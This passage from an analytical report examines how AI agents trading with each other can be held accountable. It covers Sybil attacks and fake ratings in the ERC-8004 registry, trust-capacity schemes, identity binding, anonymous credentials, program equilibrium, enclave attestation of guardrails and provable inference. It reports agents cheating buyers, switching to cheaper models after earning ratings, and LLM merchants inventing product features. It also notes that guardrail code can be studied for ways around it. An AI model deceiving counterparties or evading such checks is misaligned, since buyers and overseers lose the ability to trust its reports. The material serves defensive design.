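Gatta and colleagues then add future income. If reputation changes very slowly and there is no stake, a better record increases the temptation to cheat whenever θ(1 − β) is greater than f, where β is the weight the agent gives to the next period. With θ at 0.6 and f at 0.1, this happens when β is below 0.83. Among sellers this impatient, the best-rated ones have the most to gain from cheating, so a buyer who takes a high rating as a sign of safety could be mistaken.

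In the simulations, a new identity attracts only 1% of the maximum volume. Making a cheater start again from there generally deters cheating better than letting it keep its old name with a lower rating. This fits Friedman and Resnick's result, since a fresh start hurts only if newcomers get little business. Larger stakes also lead honest agents to put less effort into earning good ratings, because extra business becomes less profitable. These results come from theory rather than market data, and the model assumes that ratings are genuine.

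### Fake ratings in a live registry

A cheat can also use many names at once. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identifiers and has them vouch for each other. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites two results on how hard this is to prevent. John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no useful scoring rule can resist them if it treats all participants alike. An attacker can copy the whole network of ratings, with one of its own identifiers in place of the best-rated seller, and such a rule has to give that identifier the same top score.

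Xiong and colleagues found the ratings in the ERC-8004 agent registry no more reliable than its listings. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of whatever numbers reviewers submit, and reviewers don't have to prove they have ever dealt with the agent. The registry rejects ratings from an agent's own owner or operator, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
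|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

One fake rating is often enough to distort an agent's average. Among ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, a single extra 100 lifts the median agent's average to 90. The registry doesn't enforce that scale, so a single rating can also wipe out a long record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

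The share of flagged reviewers is less certain than the cost of a rating. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets trace back to the same original source of funds. Strangers who withdrew from the same exchange account could also share a source, so the flags don't prove common control. But the largest groups worked through long lists of agents with the same scores and tags, which suggests automation. The study didn't test whether any buyer lost money as a result. On Base, the median agent had received only about $0.70 in payments, so there was little to steal.

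An ERC-8004 identity is also a transferable token, so a seller leaving the market can sell its identity along with the ratings. The prospect of that sale gives the seller a reason to stay honest until it leaves, but a cheat can buy an identity with good ratings.

### Repairs to the rating system

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard:

- Put overall ratings on one fixed scale.
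- Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, and cap each reviewer's influence.
- Require each rating to refer to a real payment or task.
- Make influence over a score more expensive as the money at stake grows.
- Treat reviewers with a common source of funds as one reviewer.

Most of these measures would do little alone. A median resists fake ratings only while they make up less than half the total, and flagged reviewers supplied more than 90% of ratings on two of the three blockchains. An attacker can cheaply fake proof of payment by paying itself, and Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments already stay within linked clusters of addresses. Grouping reviewers by their source of funds would catch many such attackers until they learn to fund each wallet from a different source.

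Another approach is to let an agent's score depend on who is checking it. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a system in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A buyer can pay a stranger only if chains of these trust links connect them and have enough unused capacity. If honest agents have extended two links of $10 each to a cheat, all honest buyers together can have at most $20 at risk with that cheat at any time, however many Sybils it creates. In the paper's tests, adding 10,000 Sybils left the amount at risk unchanged, while under a simple count of positive ratings it grew 10,000-fold.

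Each payment reserves capacity along its route until the buyer gives feedback. Positive feedback frees the capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller for the amount of the payment. Neutral feedback only frees the capacity, and negative feedback destroys it.

A new seller has no links, so it pays a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of capacity from one of the system's trusted starting points. A newcomer that pays $100 and then steals $100 gains nothing. The fee works much like Friedman and Resnick's dues. An honest data cleaner that paid $100 would need the profit from two and a half jobs to recover the fee, although it could start with a smaller fee and smaller jobs.

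AgentValve caps the amount at risk at any moment, but not the total that buyers can lose over time. If a buyer doesn't notice bad work before the feedback deadline, the system treats the feedback as neutral and frees the capacity, so the seller can cheat again. The scheme also needs a dense network of trust. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from real Ethereum transactions, and it lacked the capacity for 44% of the payments they sampled.

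Cost is another obstacle for small deals. Approving a typical payment on Ethereum costs $0.04 to $0.21, while the average x402 payment outside linked clusters is about $0.63. A cheaper blockchain would reduce the approval cost.

AgentValve is also vulnerable to griefing, which means accepting a loss to impose one on someone else, for spite or leverage. A malicious buyer can pay honest sellers to build up links, then leave negative feedback that destroys capacity between honest agents. The system limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what the attacker paid to honest agents.

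Any rating system also has to allow for mistaken complaints, or it will drive out honest sellers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a penalty for marketplaces that see complaints but can't check who is right. In each round a seller's rating r, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by

c(1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ)

and nothing happens if the complaint rate is below τ. They set τ at about 7.5%, somewhat above the rate at which satisfied customers complain by mistake. The constant c sets the overall severity. The λr term makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully and report fewer of their lies. With λ at 3.6, a seller rated 0.9 loses about two and a half times as much as one rated 0.2 for the same complaint rate. In a simulated market, honest sellers kept all their sales under this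 rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that made no allowance for mistakes.

### Can a record discipline an agent at all?

Hu and colleagues think repairs like these are misguided because agents don't meet the conditions that reputation depends on. They list eight, including a lasting identity, past behaviour that predicts future behaviour, and penalties that hurt. An agent is an assembly of a model, a prompt, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the same name. Anyone can easily copy or delete an agent. Its model's weights don't change with experience, so it learns nothing lasting from a penalty. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents, and that constraints set in advance and constant monitoring should replace it.

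The penalty can fall on the principal. In the data-cleaning job, the principal chooses the model and the prompt, and keeps the $100. If the principal would lose later orders because of a bad record, it has a reason to set up the agent to work honestly, whether or not the agent can suffer.

Hu and colleagues accept this for today's services with identifiable operators. They expect it to weaken as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for things they didn't understand or control. It fails completely when an agent has no principal, such as an abandoned program that is still running or one that pays its own costs.

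The reply seems right for most current trade. Hu and colleagues explain that reputation works for companies, which also have no bodies or feelings, because the people behind them lose money and jobs. The same is true of any agent whose owner wants future business. Hu and colleagues also overstate a theoretical result they rely on. Friedman and Resnick prove that most cooperation survives when pseudonyms are free, with a loss of α/(2 − α), but Hu and colleagues cite them as proving that it collapses.

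Yang and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence on whether penalties affect the models themselves. Four models, all now well behind the frontier, wrote product listings in competition with other merchants. Lower ratings and lost sales alone barely changed how often the models invented product features. Invention fell sharply only when a drop in rating also triggered a note prompting the model to reconsider its recent behaviour, and the note stayed in the model's memory. Compared with merchants who faced no penalty and received a generic note, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst offenders, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models.

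So Hu and colleagues have a point that a model may not respond by itself to a penalty. But a few lines of stored text were enough to make the penalty work, without any change to the weights. A principal who is losing sales has good reason to add such text. The merchants kept the same identity throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if they could start again under a new name.

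The strongest remaining part of the argument is that a seller can earn its ratings with a careful, expensive model and then silently switch to a cheap one. A principal who values its name has some reason not to, but Gatta and colleagues' model shows that the temptation can be stronger. Hu and colleagues suggest resetting an agent's reputation whenever its model, prompt, tools or memory changes, which would require some way to prove what the agent is running. A full reset after every small update would also make established sellers repeatedly earn trust from scratch, so the rule would have to distinguish major changes from minor ones.

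### What a linked record reveals

A record of an agent's deals is also a record of its principal's business. To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' wallets to the accounts that first funded them, matched addresses across three blockchains, and checked which reviewers on Base had made payments. A competitor could use the same methods to investigate an honest buyer. With AgentValve, anyone can reconstruct the trust network from public data, including who paid whom, how much, and whether the buyer was satisfied.

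An agent's purchases can reveal its owner's plans even if nobody sees the messages behind them. Suppose a small drug company's agent buys toxicity data on one compound, then a patent search, then a quote from a contract manufacturer. A rival who can link the three purchases has a good idea of what the company plans to make. Under ERC-8004, the file attached to a rating can also name the task and the tool used. A client can later revoke the rating, but the registry marks it as revoked and never deletes it.

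Some of the repairs make this exposure worse. Proof of payment ties each rating to a purchase, and grouping reviewers by their source of funds requires tracing their money. The drug company's plans are exposed even if, as Hu and colleagues argue, monitoring agents differs from monitoring people because agents have no privacy interests of their own.

Friedman and Resnick's one-per-person identifiers limit the exposure by giving each person a separate pseudonym in each arena. The drug company could buy data under one name and manufacturing under another, and nobody could link the two names through the certificates. But it would have to pay from separate wallets with no visible common source of funds, or the payments would link them.

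Someone still has to decide how broad an arena should be. Friedman and Resnick ask whether a person should have one identifier for eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, for everything on eBay, or for every online auction. A broad arena gives buyers more history to judge by and cheats more to lose, but it also links more of a person's activity to one identifier. With narrow arenas, a cheat expelled from one market can start with a clean record in the next.

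## Tying an agent to someone who can be made to pay

A court judgment can be enforced against the person or company behind an agent even if buyer and seller never meet again. The threat of one may therefore restrain a seller that plans to take one $100 payment and disappear, although a public record doesn't.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability has legal force only when an agent is tied to someone who can be made to pay. A buyer can watch everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue, and ruining a cheat's reputation doesn't get the buyer's money back. To bring a claim, the buyer needs evidence that a particular agent did the damage and a reliable way to trace that agent to a specific person or firm. The paper slightly overstates its case, because money that a seller posts in advance can compensate a buyer who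 never learns the seller's name. If nobody has set money aside, though, the buyer needs both the evidence and the way to trace the agent.

### Identity binding, certificates and agent IDs

An agent isn't a legal person, so a court can't order it to pay. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to license plates, which tie a car to a driver through a registry. The person bound to an agent need not bear all the responsibility. If an employee's agent cheats a supplier, the manager who reviewed the agent's actions and the company may share the blame.

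Certificates and agent IDs often accompany identity binding. A certificate contains a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. An agent ID contains a unique identifier and can also include certificates and a link to the bound identity. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of a system, roughly one user's session with it, because the same model can behave very differently from one session to another.

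| | Who issues it | What the counterparty sees | Who can name the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Whoever checked the identity, such as a platform or a trusted intermediary | Anything from a full name to the bare fact that a real person is responsible | Whoever holds the identity record, and anyone with a right to request it |
| Certificate | The user, the company running the agent, or an outside auditor | A claim about the agent | Nobody, unless the certificate includes a name |
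| Agent ID | Usually the company running the agent | The identifier, plus whatever details the issuer chooses to show | Anyone with access to the user's details |

An agent's ID can show different things to different parties. A counterparty might see the agent's past incidents, while only a government authority could see the user's name. Alternatively, an intermediary could hold the name and reveal it when someone needs redress, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues (2025) leave open who should be able to request the name, and on what grounds.

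A counterparty also has to know that the ID is genuine. According to the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, this means knowing that nobody altered the ID on the way, that it comes from the issuer it names, that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and that the issuer deserves trust. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures prove who issued the ID. It is harder to stop someone from attaching an honest agent's ID to a different agent, and no technical check can show that the issuer deserves trust.

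### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the buyer in the data-cleaning job has an 80% chance of tracing the seller's principal, and then a 50% chance of proving that the seller delivered junk. The chance of a penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The seller gains $60 by cheating, so the penalty has to be at least 60/0.4, or $150. A seller that can't do the work gains the full $100, so keeping it out takes a penalty of at least $250.

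Ordinary damages for breach of contract would also come to about $150, because they are meant to give the buyer the value the seller promised. So at these odds contract law is just enough to deter a capable seller, if suing costs the buyer nothing. If the chance of tracing falls to 50%, the penalty has to be $240 and ordinary damages are no longer enough.

### Principals with nothing to lose

The calculation assumes that the principal can pay. Suppose the seller is a shell company with $50 in the bank, whose owner withdraws each payment as soon as it arrives. A court can order the company to pay $150, but the buyer can't collect more than $50. The expected penalty is then 0.4 × 50 = $20, so cheating earns $80 on average, while honest work earns $40. Better tracing wouldn't solve this, because even a certain loss of $50 is less than the $60 gain from cheating. Lawyers and economists call such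 a company judgment-proof.

Three remedies are common in other industries:

- **Minimum assets.** A rule could require every seller to keep enough money to pay its penalties. For an agent this can be a lot, because it may finish many jobs before the first judgment arrives. If a seller delivers junk on 1,000 jobs, tracing one of them will probably expose them all. With half the complaints proved at $150 each, the seller would owe $75,000. Such a requirement would also exclude honest sellers who don't have the money.
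- **Insurance.** An insurer can pay buyers that the seller can't, but cover alone doesn't deter cheating. Say one seller in five cheats and each cheat costs the insurer $60 per job on average. A flat premium would be $12, leaving honest sellers with $28 and cheats with $88, so cheating still pays $60 more. The insurer has to test agents or inspect their work so that it can charge likely cheats more. Policies also tend to exclude deliberate fraud, which could leave the buyer without cover when it matters most.
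- **Liability for the platform or provider.** If the marketplace has to pay, the buyer doesn't need to trace anyone. With one seller in five cheating and half the cases proved, the marketplace would pay out $15 per job on average. It would then have good reason to spend money on checking sellers or to demand deposits from them. The company that made the underlying model is a less suitable target, because it may know nothing about the job. If it released the model for download, it can't stop anyone from using it either.

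Platform liability seems the most practical remedy for small deals, because a buyer who lost $100 has one known company to complain to. It has no effect if the two agents deal directly, as they can with x402.

### How agents identify themselves in late 2026

Several schemes now help websites and merchants recognise agents, but few of them lead to someone who could pay damages. The most open is Web Bot Auth, which a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

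1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The website can then recognise the same address on later visits. But as Meunier and Major explain, a valid signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or who operates it. An agent can also abandon one address and set up another. They didn't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

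*Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter of an IETF group, excludes both the identification of end users and connections between agents. The group planned to submit its specification for approval in April 2026, but the specification was still a working draft in September.

Payment networks also choose which agents to approve. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025 (Visa, 2025), uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* shows merchants how to check that a request comes from an agent Visa has approved. Further signatures help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by late October 2026 and expected to double that number within months.

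Other payment schemes are at an earlier stage. Ant International, a payments company, is developing a "know your agent" framework with Visa and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body responsible for chip card standards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments.

A card payment can be traced to someone, because banks have to check who their customers are. But these schemes mainly give a merchant information about a buyer's agent, and the buyer in the data-cleaning job needs information about the seller. A payment company has usually checked a seller that accepts cards, but a seller that accepts only x402 payments may not have been checked at all.

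Governments have mostly published guidance or asked questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published a concept paper on agent identity that asked organisations how they use agents and which standards they follow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the work as exploratory.

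China has moved faster, releasing seven national standards in June 2026 that cover how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). They are guidance rather than binding rules, according to Sina's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

None of these schemes creates a general legal duty for an agent to reveal its principal. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act creates a narrower duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Those people may still not know which system it is, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2024, and the required disclosure doesn't include whom to sue.

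### Splitting the link between two agencies

The simplest way to make a principal traceable is to show its name to everyone its agent deals with, but the drug company from the previous section would then reveal its plans to every supplier. A Chinese national system described by He and colleagues avoids this through "split-knowledge binding", which splits the link between agent and person across two agencies so that neither can identify the person on its own.

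The link is set up as follows:

1. The principal opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks her identity, including her face.
2. The ministry sends SIC a reference number and confirms that she is a real person, but doesn't give her name. SIC always gets the same number for her, while any other organisation would get a different one.
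3. SIC issues her a digital identifier. She installs SIC's software on her own device and registers a public key for her agent.
4. SIC issues a credential that links her identifier to the agent's key. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.
5. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it creates a fresh proof that a verified principal stands behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps a copy.

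She repeats only the registration for each further agent, not the face check. For a company, a national business registry takes the ministry's place.

After this, the ministry knows the name behind the reference number but nothing about the agent, while SIC knows the agent but not the name. To trace a cheat, a legal authority must compel SIC to hand over the number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name, so only the authority learns both who the person is and which agent is theirs.

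This protects principals well against businesses. A service can't sell or leak a name it never had, and a thief who copies one agency's database gets only half of the link. But the system still reveals a good deal:

- An agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so services can pool their records and build a profile of it. If the agent books one household's appointments, the profile may be enough to identify the owner.
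- SIC can see that several agents belong to the same person, because they all share one reference number.
- The state can compel both agencies. Only law and procedure prevent an improper trace, the system doesn't notify the person, and no single body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse.

The state can also cut off all of a principal's agents by revoking their credentials. He and colleagues admit that the rules for who may order this and how a principal could appeal are still unsettled. They conclude that such a system is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the authorities, but decline to say whether China meets that condition.

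He runs a company that helped develop the system and has a stake in the venture that operates it, and the other three authors work for institutions involved in it. They wrote before the public launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, and give no figures on use. Their account is good evidence of how the designers meant the system to work, but not of how often the authorities trace people or whether cheating falls, and outsiders can't inspect the system to find out.

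Tracing is also a lot of work for a $100 job. The buyer can't look up the seller privately and has to persuade an authority to compel two agencies. If that succeeds for one complaint in twenty, the chance of a penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the penalty has to be $2,400. The agent's fixed identifier helps a little, because many cheated buyers can point to the same agent and complain together.

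### Proving something without giving a name

Cryptography can hide more than an institutional split can. In an anonymous credential, which Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya made practical in 2001, an issuer checks the principal and signs a set of facts about it, such as "registered company" and "insured for $10,000". The principal's software then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the counterparty that a valid signature exists without revealing the signature itself or anything else except the facts the principal chooses. Each proof is new, so neither the counterparties nor the issuer can tell that two proofs came from the same principal.

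The facts disclosed about a principal can still reveal who it is. "Insured company" fits thousands of firms, but "insured toxicology company in Tallinn" may fit only one. A payment from a wallet whose owner is known would also identify the principal.

Many digital identity systems offer weaker protection. According to He and colleagues, the credential formats planned for the European Union's digital identity wallets reuse the same issuer signature every time a person presents a credential. An issuer that sees a presentation, perhaps with a merchant's help, can identify the person who made it. The technology doesn't prevent such tracking, although EU law prohibits it without the user's permission.

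A buyer can't claim damages from someone who is fully anonymous, so some designs include a way to recover the name. In the strongest versions, several parties each hold part of a key, and a set number of them must cooperate to identify anyone. An official who holds only one part can't do it alone, even if ordered to. Researchers who proposed a different split concede that this one resists abuse better. But it requires careful key management across institutions, and tracing stops if too few key holders are available. A government would probably appoint all the key holders anyway.

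Personhood credentials show only that a distinct real person is behind an account. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed them in 2024. The credentials work much like Friedman and Resnick's one-per-person identifiers, giving each person a separate pseudonym at each service. Services can't link these pseudonyms even if they cooperate, and the issuer can't see where anyone uses the credential.

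A personhood credential reveals less about its holder than the other designs do, but the issuer still knows who has one, and each service can link everything a person does on that service. A person's writing, purchases or payments may also identify them.

A personhood credential normally gives nobody a way to find the person, which is the larger problem in a one-off deal. The credential makes a bad record harder to escape, but the chance of tracing in the penalty calculation is still zero, so the buyer can't collect damages.

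### Rented names and careless issuers

All of these systems can end up identifying the wrong person. A cheat may pay or coerce someone to pass the identity check. Even a trace that works as designed will then lead to that person, who may have no money and may not know what the agent did. He and colleagues call this person a straw principal. They expect a black market in verified people, because other systems that require real names have produced one.

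The proposed design makes it cheap to hire straw principals, because a person who passes the face check once can register any number of agents. If a cheat pays a straw $500 and delivers junk on 1,000 jobs, the straw costs 50 cents per job, while the cheat gains $60 per job. Limiting how much business one person can back would help. With at most ten jobs per straw, the cost would rise to $50 per job, cancelling most of the gain.

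Stolen credentials cause a different kind of error, in which an innocent principal gets the blame. Suppose theft and other mistakes give an honest seller a 5% chance of being wrongly found to have cheated. The penalty needed to deter cheating then rises from $150 to $60/(0.4 − 0.05), or about $171.

Web Bot Auth only partly limits the damage from theft. An operator can withdraw a stolen key, but websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. If a signature covers only the website's name, anyone who sees one request can reuse the signature on that website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

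An issuer may also fail to do the checks it advertises. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. This can happen because dishonest sites have the most to gain from a badge that is easy to get.

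The same could happen with agents if issuers compete for customers by asking fewer questions. If 30% of an issuer's records lead to a false name or a stand-in, the chance of tracing falls from 0.8 to 0.56, and the penalty has to rise from $150 to $214. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest oversight of issuers and more openness about how they check. Making issuers pay when their records turn out to be false would give them a stronger reason to be careful.

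### Should unregistered agents be allowed to deal?

Some companies that sell identity systems already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. The argument for making it law is that agents take little effort to create and anonymity makes Sybil attacks easy. Chan and colleagues point to a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming computer-generated music through fake accounts. People like him may not join a voluntary register, since cheats have the least reason to.

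Opponents worry most about surveillance. A government that introduces the power to trace every agent for serious crime may later use it for minor offences and routine monitoring. Less anonymity can also expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers. He and colleagues list civil disputes among the uses to which tracing might spread. But a complaint about a $100 job is a civil dispute, so registration can protect small buyers only if the authorities trace people in such disputes.

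Compulsory registration could also exclude people who run agents on their own computers. If the company running an agent has to issue its ID, someone who downloads a model and runs it at home has nobody to vouch for it. A ban would then push users towards a few large providers. The Chinese design avoids this by registering agents on the principal's own device. It would still exclude people whom the face check wrongly rejects, which happens more often in some demographic groups than others. Foreign principals could have trouble too, because countries don't yet have agreements to recognise each other's agent identities.

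In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested that services could try out IDs where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in financial transactions. They said services could also limit how fast agents without IDs can make requests, but should still let them in. Meunier and Major likewise warn that a website can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. But a voluntary system can become compulsory in practice if enough services refuse unregistered agents.

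A ban on unregistered agents looks hard to justify for $100 jobs. A determined cheat can hire someone else to register in their place, few buyers will bother to trace a seller, and an unregistered seller can offer a deposit instead of a name. The case for a ban is stronger when an agent could do more harm than any deposit would cover, such as when it has access to a company's bank account.

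## Proving in advance how an agent will act

If a buyer can check, before paying, what the seller's agent will do, it doesn't need to trace or sue anyone. Programs can in principle offer each other this check because one program can read another's code, whereas people can't read each other's intentions.

### Two programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that cooperation can be rational in a single deal when agents can read each other's code. Suppose the buyer and seller in the data-cleaning job act at the same time. The buyer either sends $100 or withholds it, and the seller sends either clean data or junk.

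| | Seller cleans the data | Seller sends junk |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | Buyer +50, seller +40 | Buyer −100, seller +100 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | Buyer +150, seller −60 | Both 0 |

The seller saves $60 by cheating and the buyer saves $100, whatever the other side does. But if both cheat, they lose the gains from an honest deal. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now let each side submit a program to act for it, and let each program read the other's text first. Both sides submit this one:

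- If the two programs have identical text, the buyer's copy pays and the seller's copy cleans the data.
- If the texts differ, the buyer's copy withholds payment and the seller's copy sends junk.

The two programs' texts match, so the job goes ahead. If the seller swaps in a program that always sends junk, the texts differ, the buyer's program doesn't pay, and the seller gets 0 instead of 40. If the buyer swaps in a program that never pays, the buyer gets 0 instead of 50. Neither side gains by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it doesn't depend on penalties or later deals.

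Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself. Honest trade is one such outcome, but two matching programs could also have the seller send junk 30% of the time. That would leave the buyer $5 on average and the seller $58, and the buyer would still be worse off refusing. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium. So readable code makes honest deals possible but doesn't guarantee them. A party that can prove how it will act can also prove a threat, which also matters for escrow.

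### When the programs don't match

Requiring an exact match between two agents' code is a fragile test for cooperation, because strangers will rarely have identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two agents that would cheat each other, even if they followed the same rule, because one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

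One repair is for each program to search for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and to cooperate only if it finds one. Each program's choice then depends on the other's, which looks circular, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both can find such a proof and cooperate.

1. If S had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
2. The programs are simple enough that the proof system can establish step 1 itself.
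3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
4. So a proof of S exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

These programs cooperate with partners whose code differs from their own, and a cheat can't exploit them as long as the proof system proves only true statements. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of results of this kind.

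Another fix uses simulation instead of proof. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. If ε is 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average. A seller that always sends junk gets paid only when the buyer's program cooperates outright, so it earns $10 on average, compared with $40 for honest work.

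Simulation suits language models better than proof does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be impossible, but another program can still run the network. The original design has problems with three or more parties, because each simulation starts several more. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers.

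A language model could also read the other side's code and judge what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner over ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

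If a buyer's model misjudged honest and dishonest sellers equally often, 12% of the time, a cheat would make $12 on average and an honest seller about $35, which would be enough to deter cheating. But these programs weren't written to fool a reader. A cheat could test thousands of versions against a copy of the buyer's model and submit one that passes.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used ordinary English instead of code. Claude Opus 4.6 read nine strategies in pairs and applied their rules for when to share a sum of money with the other player. The strategy that always kept everything finished last, and the winner shared only with players who would share with it. This approach tolerates differences in wording, but the model may occasionally misread a strategy. In the tournament, the model carried out each strategy as written, whereas a stranger's agent can show a fair strategy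 and run another.

### Showing which code is running

The identity schemes in the previous section don't close this gap. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Remote attestation can show what is running. It relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including from its owner. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps:

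1. The seller loads a program into the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program takes the buyer's request, and possibly a secret input from the seller, and produces an output.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the program's fingerprint and a hash of the request and output.
4. The buyer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published source code, and checks that the second hash matches what it sent and received.

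Jin and colleagues used this to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens them for problems. The guardrail was public, while the agent and its prompt stayed secret. The researchers tried altering the guardrail's code, the signed document and the reply, and the checks caught every attempt. The guardrail and the agent ran 25 to 38% slower inside the enclave, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, a trivial difference for a $100 job.

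The attestation proved only that a guardrail ran. One guardrail caught just 54% of unsafe content in tests, and a dishonest developer can study the public code for ways around the guardrail. The language model also ran outside the enclave, on its provider's servers, so the buyer had to trust the provider to run the model it named.

The hardware can fail too. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Web 4.0* that attackers have already compromised Intel's SGX enclaves through side channels, which leak secrets through traces such as timing. Physical access is especially worrying in deals between strangers, because the seller may own the machine meant to guarantee its honesty. Running the enclave at a large cloud provider helps, but the buyer then has to trust that provider.

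### Proving which model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an output without relying on special hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains. A similar system for models with public weights appeared the same month, from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Both follow roughly these steps:

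1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights.
2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware.
3. It runs the request and encodes every intermediate value in a form where one wrong step would disturb almost the whole encoding.
4. It answers checks at random points of the encoding, which the provider can't predict when it commits to the values.
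5. The client verifies those answers against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without rerunning the model.

In Solberg's tests, proving 4,096 tokens (word fragments) from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for a million-token data-cleaning job would cost about $16, two fifths of the seller's $40 profit. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times for a much larger model.

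Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices between words, but each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks one token at a time, doesn't check random choices, and passes replies that the provider cut short. Converting the model to whole numbers also changes it. Sable's version picked the same next token as the original 86% of the time, though for the newer models its scores on two standard tests were within 1.7 points of the original's.

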